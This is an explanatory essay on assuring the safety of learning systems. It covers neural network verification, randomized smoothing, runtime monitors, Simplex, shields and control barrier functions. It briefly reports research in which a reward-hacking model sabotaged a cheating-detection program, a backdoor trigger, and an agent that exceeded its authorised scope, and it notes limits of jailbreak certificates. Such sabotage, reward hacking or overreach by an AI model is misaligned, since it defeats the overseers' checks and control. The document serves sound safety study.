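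All these researchers supplied bad examples on purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a case closer to an accident in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12 per cent of the time. The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, although the model still learned to cheat.

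The training data still caused the behaviour, as the comparison groups show, but researchers failed to predict it. Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real ones very surprising. Now that the effect is known, developers can test for it and choose their training instructions accordingly, so prediction can improve with experience. But the first company to train a model on such data by mistake would have had no reason to test its answers on unrelated subjects such as ruling the world.

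### Written rules

Developers also try to state their intentions in words. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, long documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents affect a model mainly through training, where developers use them to generate examples and score answers. No processor executes them as code, so a rule in one of them is only one more influence on the model's behaviour, whereas the tank's limiting code can prevent an action.

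Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested how well models follow their developers' published guidelines. They extracted more than 100 statements about behaviour from these documents, generated requests to test each one, and used the developers' own models to judge the answers. This is a modest standard, because a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's own model is the judge. Across 16 models from six developers, they found systematic inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent between developers.

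The rules themselves are part of the problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as fairness to customers and a company's profit. Twelve leading models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 of them. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models' responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common on requests where the models disagreed strongly. The three AI models used to judge compliance agreed only moderately about what counted as a violation.

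These requests were deliberately difficult, so the figures are weak evidence of how often models break the rules in ordinary use. They do show a limit to the idea of matching the designer's intention. If a document requires a model to assume that users mean well and also to avoid helping with harm, the two rules conflict when a request is borderline. Unless the document specifies which rule takes priority, the designers have not stated a single intention for the model to match.

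Someone who asks an AI agent to repair one program has not authorised it to change others, and the agent's developer will normally agree. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had the code, the training data and every learned parameter, so it had as much control over the causes of the model's behaviour as anyone can have, but it still needed tests to find out that the model did not behave as intended.

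### The responsibility gap

If designers cannot predict what a learning system will do, they may not be responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible. He wrote that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning in use can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

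Matthias did not think better engineering would close the gap. A machine that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results are unknown, so learning this way involves some mistakes.

The usual reply is that releasing an unpredictable system is itself an act, which the company fully controls. Even if the company cannot foresee everything its system will do, it can foresee that some of the system's actions will be harmful, and it can decide to wait. Similarly, the law makes the keeper of a dangerous animal, such as a tiger, pay for the injuries it causes, even if he could not have known whom it would attack or when.

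Courts have started to consider this question for software. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, although the airline's policy did not allow this. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

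The reply works well for compensation, which a court can order a company to pay even if nobody there did anything wrong, but it is harder to apply to blame. Suppose a developer trained a model on carelessly written code in 2024, tested it thoroughly by the standards of the time, and released it, and the model then gave someone dangerous advice. The developer chose to take a risk, but not this kind of risk, which nobody knew existed. It might owe the victim money without deserving much blame. Responsibility may also be divided between the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it and the user who gave it instructions, each of whom controlled only part of what happened.

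Still, Matthias's argument sets too high a standard for prediction. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down this year, but it knows roughly how many will, so it is expected to have the money to pay the claims. Test results give developers the same kind of knowledge. OpenAI could not have listed the occasions on which GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its authority, but it knew there would be some, and if it had released the model anyway, it would have been responsible for that decision. Samuel was closer to the truth about responsibility than about intentions, since a machine without a will of its own cannot take the blame in place of the people who chose to use it.

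## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Developers can sometimes prove that a learned component will never do a particular thing, even if they cannot predict everything it will do. A trained neural network is a fixed series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations, so they can calculate limits on its outputs without knowing why training produced its weights. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns arbitrary programs.

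*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the standard form of the problem. Someone chooses a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that none of these inputs leads to an unsafe output. For the tank's learned controller, the inputs could be all sensor readings from 85 to 90 °C, and the unsafe outputs could be all heater powers above 0.1.

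For an image classifier, the inputs are usually all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the unsafe outputs are all wrong labels. Researchers call the classifier locally robust around that photograph if it labels all of these images correctly. Testing can't establish this because there are too many images to try. A typical test image consists of 150,528 numbers, and if each can go up one step, down one step or stay the same, there are 3^150,528 possible images.

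### Bounding and splitting

Many networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

Suppose x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the property to prove is that y is at most 0.3. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

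1. 2x − 1 is between −0.2 and 0.2, and so is 1 − 2x.
2. Each ReLU therefore gives a result between 0 and 0.2.
3. Their sum, y, is between 0 and 0.4.

This bound is correct but too weak to prove that y ≤ 0.3. It allows both ReLUs to output 0.2 at once, which can't happen because one reaches 0.2 only at x = 0.6 and the other only at x = 0.4.

Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. When x is between 0.4 and 0.5, 2x − 1 is never positive, so its ReLU gives 0. The other ReLU gives at most 0.2, so y ≤ 0.2. When x is between 0.5 and 0.6, the first ReLU gives at most 0.2 and the other gives 0, so y ≤ 0.2 again. The two halves cover every permitted x, so the property is true.

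A better bound can make the split unnecessary. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 0.2)/2. Putting this line in place of both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (2x − 1 + 0.2)/2 + (1 − 2x + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

The x terms cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, record how each ReLU depends on x.

Modern verifiers combine these ideas. They compute a bound, and if it is too weak they split the problem and compute a bound for each part. They also look for counterexamples. If the property had been y ≤ 0.1, trying x = 0.4 would have disproved it, since y is then 0.2. A verifier that runs out of time outputs "unknown".

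### Why the cost can explode

A verifier can split on a ReLU instead of the input range, treating positive and negative z as separate cases. Once it has split on every ReLU, the network is a linear formula in each case, and standard methods can determine whether the property holds. But n ReLUs produce up to 2^n cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10^90, too many to check individually.

No known method avoids this explosion for every network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a simple property is NP-complete. This means that anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a method that always found counterexamples quickly would also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted fast solutions for decades.

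The proof of hardness builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. Each puzzle has a list of conditions, and each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. Write 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

is 1 if at least one of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up these results for n conditions can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. (Extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, including the hardest ones.

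Real networks are usually much easier to verify than the worst case. Over a limited range of inputs, many ReLUs receive only positive or only negative numbers, so they need no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

### Collision avoidance

The first substantial test of their verifier was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a problem for the computers that regulators approve for aircraft. A set of 45 prototype networks replaced the table and took up less than 3 MB. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which described the other aircraft's position, direction and speed relative to the system's own aircraft. Each network scored five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a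 weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Engineers had tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in a situation between the tested ones. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within specified ranges of distance, angle and speed. They also found an input for which one network advised a different turn from the one the table prescribed. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

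Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks they checked. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the verifier had revealed a mistake in the specification.

The proofs were slow. Proving a related property about distant aircraft took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. The proofs do not establish whether an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move.

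### The 2026 competition

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results of an annual contest. Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, finding 139 properties true and 47 false. A deliberately simple tool that computes bounds but never splits proved only 54 of the 139.

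The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like the one above with splitting, and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. Its results on six sets of questions show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters (learned numbers) | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
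| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its size, its design and how much its input is allowed to change. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change. The tiny vision transformers use the same kind of design as language models, which multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input. Straight-line bounds are less accurate for such products than for ReLUs.

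The 94 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many practical questions verifiers can answer. Contestants propose most of the questions and vote on which to include, and the winning team had proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 sets. In one set designed to be difficult, the team solved 38 of 60 questions.

Developers can make verification easier by training networks for it, but this lowers their accuracy. One network in the difficult set sorts small photographs into ten categories. It classifies 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, and for 66 per cent the verifier can prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel may change by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures are 57 and 35 per cent.

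### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and can have bugs. The organisers awarded 10 points for each correct result and deducted 150 for each incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties: Agate for 955 answers, NeuralSAT for 94, nnenum for 58, and the other five for a total of 28, including one for the winner. These figures include missing or invalid counterexamples, so some of the underlying verdicts may have been right. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University had Claude write in two months, came second and had no penalties.

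The penalties probably miss the most dangerous kind of error, which is reporting that a property is true when it is false. The organisers can check a report that a property is false by running the network on the tool's counterexample, but they have nothing to check when a tool reports that a property is true, so that answer stands unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, estimates a network's range of outputs from samples and reports a property as proved if the estimate contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, meaning that they can be wrong, but 204 of them still counted as correct.

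Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. These results may be correct, but the designers of that set had removed the cases with easily found counterexamples, so a false result would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties on other sets.

To catch bugs in verifiers, one set of questions contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. That program would reject a faulty proof caused by a bug in a verifier, just as Lean rejects a faulty proof written by an AI model.

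Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds after every operation. Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic in the verifier itself, for speed, and acknowledged that they could not guarantee its answers. Rounding rarely matters if the proof leaves some margin. An upper bound of 0.2 on y is good evidence that y stays below 0.3 in the real network, but much weaker evidence that it stays below 0.2000001.

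### Randomized smoothing

Bounds tend to get looser with every layer they pass through, which makes very large networks hard to verify this way. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by ignoring how the network works inside. In exchange, it accepts a small probability of error. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) describe the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*:

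1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Output the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the original image smaller than R can alter the output, where

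R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed number falls with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its numbers, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An R of 0.64 covers a change of up to 163 brightness steps out of 255 in one number, or 16 steps in each of 100 numbers. An R of 0.64 covers less than half a step in each number if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528.

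The method works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of each label can't change by much, whatever the classifier does. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible case. For a change of size d, the share of the most common label can fall from p_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

In the example, a change of 0.64 can reduce the leading label's probability from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, and another label can then overtake it.

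Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They allowed at most a 0.1 per cent chance that sampling error would make the certified R too large. This guarantee is stronger than one from ordinary testing, though both rely on samples. The person issuing the certificate generates the noise, so the samples are independent, and the result covers even changes an attacker chooses deliberately.

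On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, smoothing could certify the correct label for 49 per cent of test images against changes smaller than 0.5, and for 12 per cent against changes of up to 3. These were the best results on ImageNet when the paper appeared in February 2019, but other researchers improved on them later that year. Smoothing made the classifier less accurate on unaltered images, and certifying each image took 110 seconds.

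### Language models

Local robustness is hard even to define for a language model, because adding a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In an image, by contrast, changing the brightness of one pixel does not change what the image shows.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show one way to define a small change. Some of them detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. Others detect medical questions. The researchers generated many rewordings of each sentence and used a language model to convert each one into 30 numbers. They then took the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the rewordings and asked whether the classifier gave every point in the box the right label.

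As the table shows, the answer was no for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. This does not necessarily mean that the network fails on real sentences, because a point in a box may not correspond to one. The proofs for the other 418 boxes also give limited assurance, since a user may choose a rewording that falls outside the box.

For complete language models, researchers have certified much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives bounds on attention that are guaranteed to hold when the model's input changes slightly. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others. The bounds cover the first two of the 12 layers in the smallest version of GPT-2, for five sample inputs. The largest Llama 3 model has more than 3,000 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2, which the paper calls a "production-scale language model".

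Smoothing can handle larger models. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of it to Llama 3 to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method makes many copies of the user's text, randomly deletes parts of each copy instead of adding noise, and combines the results.

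A simple version shows how this can produce a guarantee. Suppose a prompt has 100 words and each copy keeps ten of them, chosen at random. If an attacker changes three words, about 73 per cent of the copies contain none of the changed words, so the attacker can affect at most 27 per cent. If the model refuses the original request in more than 77 per cent of copies, it must still refuse the altered request in a majority of them.

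Cheng and colleagues report that, in tests, their defence reduced the success rate of one type of automated attack from 84.2 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The certificate itself covers only a limited number of changes to a given prompt, so it does not apply if an attacker rewrites the whole request, for example in Morse code.

Other researchers are trying to bound how often a model produces unsafe output, rather than prove that it never does. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), earlier methods for measuring rare behaviour gave estimates with no guarantee of accuracy, and the paper proposes a method that would provide one. Even a reliable probability would not apply to attackers, because they do not choose prompts at random. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests using the theory of formal languages to predict what a given type of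 model can and cannot do, rather than what a particular model will do. Nobody appears to have proved that a complete, widely used language model is honest or harmless, even over a modest range of prompts.

### Stability and correctness

The main objection to this research is that most of its proofs are about stability, which is a poor substitute for the properties people want. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable, and the formula for R gives it an infinite radius. Researchers avoid this problem by counting only the images that the classifier labels correctly, which requires test images that people have already labelled. For a new photograph, a certificate can show that the classifier's answer is stable but not that it is right.

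Honesty is harder still to prove, because nobody knows how to describe all dishonest answers as a set of outputs. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes proving that an output meets a stated specification from proving that it is correct about the world, for example that a diagnosis is right. The paper does not attempt the second kind of proof, which would need a mathematical description of the world. Proofs about ordinary prompts can also miss hidden behaviour. The model that Betley's team trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase could be stable around every prompt that doesn't contain the phrase.

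Supporters of verification can reply that a component doesn't need to be correct in every respect if the system around it depends on only one of its properties. The ACAS Xu proofs cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds chosen because they matter to pilots, not just small areas around known examples. Two tools in the competition settled all 80 questions about the stability of the drone controller, although they used a simplified model of how the drone flies.

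The tank's learned controller is another good candidate for verification. If it responds to the last ten sensor readings, there are far too many combinations to test, but ten inputs are few for a verifier. The verifier could try to prove that the power never exceeds (90.5 − m)/5 when the latest reading is m, whatever the other nine readings are. Under the tank's assumptions, this limit alone would keep the liquid at or below 90 °C, though the controller might still waste electricity or leave the liquid too cold. If the proof failed, a runtime monitor could enforce the same limit.

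This reply is convincing for controllers like these, because engineers can say in advance which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. It is weaker for systems that use cameras, because nobody can specify the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. A proof about a self-driving car therefore needs a separate bound on how often its perception is wrong.

The guarantee is weaker still for language models. Verified sentence classifiers have been suggested as filters that screen requests before they reach a larger model. A filter's task is narrow enough for a proof, but the proof helps only if it covers the requests people actually send, and an attacker will look for requests it doesn't cover.

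## Limiting a self-regulating system while it runs

If nobody can prove that the tank's learned controller is safe, engineers can still stop its unsafe commands from reaching the heater. A runtime monitor is a simple program that checks each command and blocks or replaces those outside set limits. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and the fallback are safe. The fallback is the command or simpler controller used when the monitor rejects a command.

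Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the design with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have verified. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, remove or change any, and they give it a time limit. A verified check then tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program misses the time limit or gets the order wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and it would still be correct if a person did the sorting in place of the fast program.

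This works because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Checking that 1,000 items are in order takes 999 comparisons, while sorting them with bubble sort can take almost 500,000.

### Where the monitor sits

Self-adaptive software usually runs in a loop. It measures its surroundings and its own state, analyses whether it is meeting its goals, plans a change if it is not, and acts on the plan. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, MAPE-K, named for its four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) and the knowledge they share. Here "monitor" means the measuring step, not a runtime monitor. The paper distinguishes the managed system, which does the useful work, from the managing system, which runs the loop and adjusts the managed system.

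The tank has two loops of this kind. In every time step, the controller reads the sensor, compares the temperature with its target, chooses a heater power and sends the command. Every night, a slower loop analyses the day's readings and changes the controller's settings. The runtime monitor sits between planning and acting in the fast loop, so every command passes through it before reaching the heater. As long as the nightly loop has no access to the monitor's rules, it can change what the controller proposes but not what the monitor allows.

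### An invariant for the tank

The monitor needs a limit on the power u that depends only on the sensor reading m.

1. The sensor is within 0.5 °C of the true temperature, so T ≤ m + 0.5.
2. The disturbance adds at most 1 °C, so the next temperature is at most (m + 0.5) − 2 + 5u + 1, or m − 0.5 + 5u.
3. This is at most 90 if 5u ≤ 90.5 − m.

The proof of the limiting code showed only that the code enforces this limit, which is 0.5 at a reading of 88. The derivation connects the limit to the temperature of the liquid.

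The monitor must also allow at least one power at every step. If the liquid is at or below 90 °C, the reading is at most 90.5, so 90.5 − m is not negative and u = 0 is allowed. Every allowed power then keeps the liquid at or below 90 °C in the next step, where the same argument applies. Since the liquid starts at or below 90 °C, "T ≤ 90" is an invariant, like a loop invariant in a program proof, with time steps in place of iterations.

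The argument does not depend on how the controller chooses u, so the guarantee holds after every nightly update without a new proof or new tests.

The monitor reduces performance somewhat. It allows full power at readings up to 85.5 and restricts the heater above that. With no disturbance, holding the liquid at a steady temperature takes a power of 0.4, which replaces the 2 °C lost in each step. The monitor allows that much power only up to a reading of 88.5, so an owner can't keep the liquid at 89.5 °C, even though that would be safe without disturbances.

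The invariant also depends on the assumptions about the tank. If the liquid is at 90 °C and a hot inflow produces a disturbance of 4 °C, the next temperature is 90 − 2 + 4 = 92 °C even with the heater off.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known general version of this design came from a problem in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut down the whole process and the technician who wrote the code had left.

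Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote doesn't help with this. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, so the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the faulty output wins the vote. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. Their solution, the Simplex architecture, lets the new controller run the plant while an older, trusted one stands by to take over if something goes wrong.

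The difficult part is deciding when to switch. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable states, in which the fallback can still keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor must switch while the system is still in a recoverable state.

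A common method is to calculate how far the system can move in one time step and switch when it comes within that distance of the edge of the recoverable region. The tank's temperature can rise by at most 4 °C per step, so a monitor of this type would turn the heater off whenever the reading was above 85.5 °C. This method is simpler than the limit derived above, but it would keep the liquid about 3 °C cooler on average than that limit allows.

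Simplex needs a proved fallback, a proved switching rule and a model of the system accurate enough to identify the recoverable states. With these, it guarantees that the system stays within its safety limits whatever the unproved controller does. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

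A fallback can also be a single manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. It uses a fixed sequence, rolling the aircraft and then pulling up.

Proving in advance that a fallback controller is safe can be as hard as proving it for the main controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace that proof, so even the fallback can be a neural network. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. This guarantee depends on the checks accurately modelling how the aircraft fly.

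### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that earn the most reward. Matthias argued that such a system must make mistakes to learn. A shield, a runtime monitor for such a system, can prevent some of those mistakes from the start.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a different hot-water tank as an example. It holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Once opened, it can therefore add up to 6 litres before it can close, so the shield keeps it shut when the level is above 93 litres.

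Nobody has to work out that figure by hand. Software treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings try to make the controller break a rule:

1. Mark every state in which a rule has been broken.
2. Mark every state from which the surroundings can force the system into a marked state, whatever the controller does.
3. Repeat the second step until there are no more states to mark.

The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. For this tank the game has 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second.

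A shield needs a precise safety rule and a model of the surroundings. The model can be rough, but it must include everything the surroundings might do. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system then never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, and that the shield blocks an action only if the action could cause harm according to the model. The guarantee no longer applies if the surroundings do something the model excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main drawback of shields, but argue that it is unavoidable because without one there is no way to know which actions are unsafe.

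A shield corrects a learning system's unsafe choices while it runs. In tests, a simulated car that learned without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In a submarine game, the shield prevented every safety violation and left the score unchanged. The shield usually has to stay on after training, because a system whose unsafe choices were always corrected may never learn to avoid them.

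Penalties alone are a poor substitute for a shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Shields that allowed only a small risk, of 0.01 or 0.001, prevented most of these accidents and led to high rewards early in training.

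Shields get less reliable when no accurate model exists and software has to learn one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated vehicle had to avoid a military zone at all times and a school during school hours. The shield relied on a learned component's estimates of how dangerous each course of action was. When the researchers trained this component beforehand, there were almost no violations. When it had to learn during the task, there were 87 and 83 per cent fewer violations than with the only two alternative methods that also reliably completed the task. Several other methods had few violations but never learned to do the task.

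An 87 per cent reduction is useful, but it is not a guarantee like the tank's, because the shield contains a learned model that has not been proved correct. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield that updated its model from experience allowed about as many violations in most environments as one with a perfect model. But the updates also disturbed the controller. In three of the environments, rewards dropped after updates to the shield, and the controller had to adapt to the new limits.

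A shield that blocked almost every action would have very few violations, so counting violations is not enough to judge a shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) also compares shields by the share of actions they still allow.

### Control barrier functions

Shields suit systems with a limited number of distinct states and actions. For quantities that vary smoothly, such as temperature or speed, engineers often use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside it. For the tank, h = 90 − T, the number of degrees left before the limit.

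Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require the controller to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the system can't cross the edge.

The tank changes in steps, so it needs the version in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025). In its simplest form, the system may use up at most a fraction s of its remaining margin in one step:

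next h ≥ (1 − s) · h.

With s = 1, the controller may use the whole margin at once, which gives the limit derived above, u ≤ 0.5. With s = 0.5, it may use only half. At a reading of 88, the liquid could be as warm as 88.5 °C, which leaves a margin of 1.5 °C, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.75 °C. In the worst case it rises by 5u − 1, so u can be at most 0.35. A smaller s makes the monitor intervene earlier and more gently.

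When a proposed command breaks the condition, the usual filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. The tank's limiting code does this by lowering u to the limit. A robot with several motors has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the nearest command. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared ways of correcting a learner's unsafe actions and recommends against choosing the nearest safe action, because this led to more interventions than substituting a different safe action and was complicated to program. The second reason hardly applies to the tank, where finding the nearest safe action takes one line of code.

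The method guarantees that the system stays in the safe region, but it needs a model of how the system responds to commands and a suitable h, which is generally hard to find for complicated systems. Ames and colleagues add that if noise or a model error pushes the system out anyway, the same condition drives it back. The tank can recover in a similar way. After the hot inflow has heated the liquid to 92 °C and the disturbance has returned to within its bounds, a monitor that turns the heater off at every reading above 90.5 °C will bring the liquid back to 90 °C within two steps.

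*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a safety filter can keep a system in the safe region while preventing it from settling where the original controller would have taken it. For example, if a robot heads straight for a target behind a pillar, the filter may prevent a collision by stopping the robot in front of the pillar and leaving it there, so it never reaches the target.

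### Checking a language model's rules before each run

A system can also check a whole controller before using it, instead of checking each action. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, October 2026) describes a self-adaptive system whose control rules come from a language model. The system uses the rules only after a probabilistic model checker has verified them for the current situation. The checker is a program that calculates the chances of specified events in a mathematical model.

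In the main test, a simulated robot had to visit three goals in order on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move succeeded with probability 0.7 and slipped to each side with probability 0.15. The requirements included reaching each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoiding the obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7.

The model checker PRISM calculates the risk in each position from the risks in the positions that can follow it. Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to the left or right with probability 0.15 each. If the risk of a later collision is 0.1 after a successful move and 0.2 after a slip to the left, and a slip to the right causes a collision at once, the total risk is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.25. PRISM does this for all positions together and uses upper and lower bounds, so a set of rules passes only if the less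 favourable bound meets the requirement.

The language model writes an ordered list of rules. One rule, for example, allows any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal, as long as it does not hit a wall and can't slip into the obstacle's path. When the robot gets a new map, the system takes these steps:

1. Build a model of the map and check the current rule list on it.
2. If the list fails, check the others in a library of stored lists.
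3. If they all fail, have the language model write a new list, using feedback from PRISM on where and why earlier attempts failed.
4. If no list passes, postpone the run.

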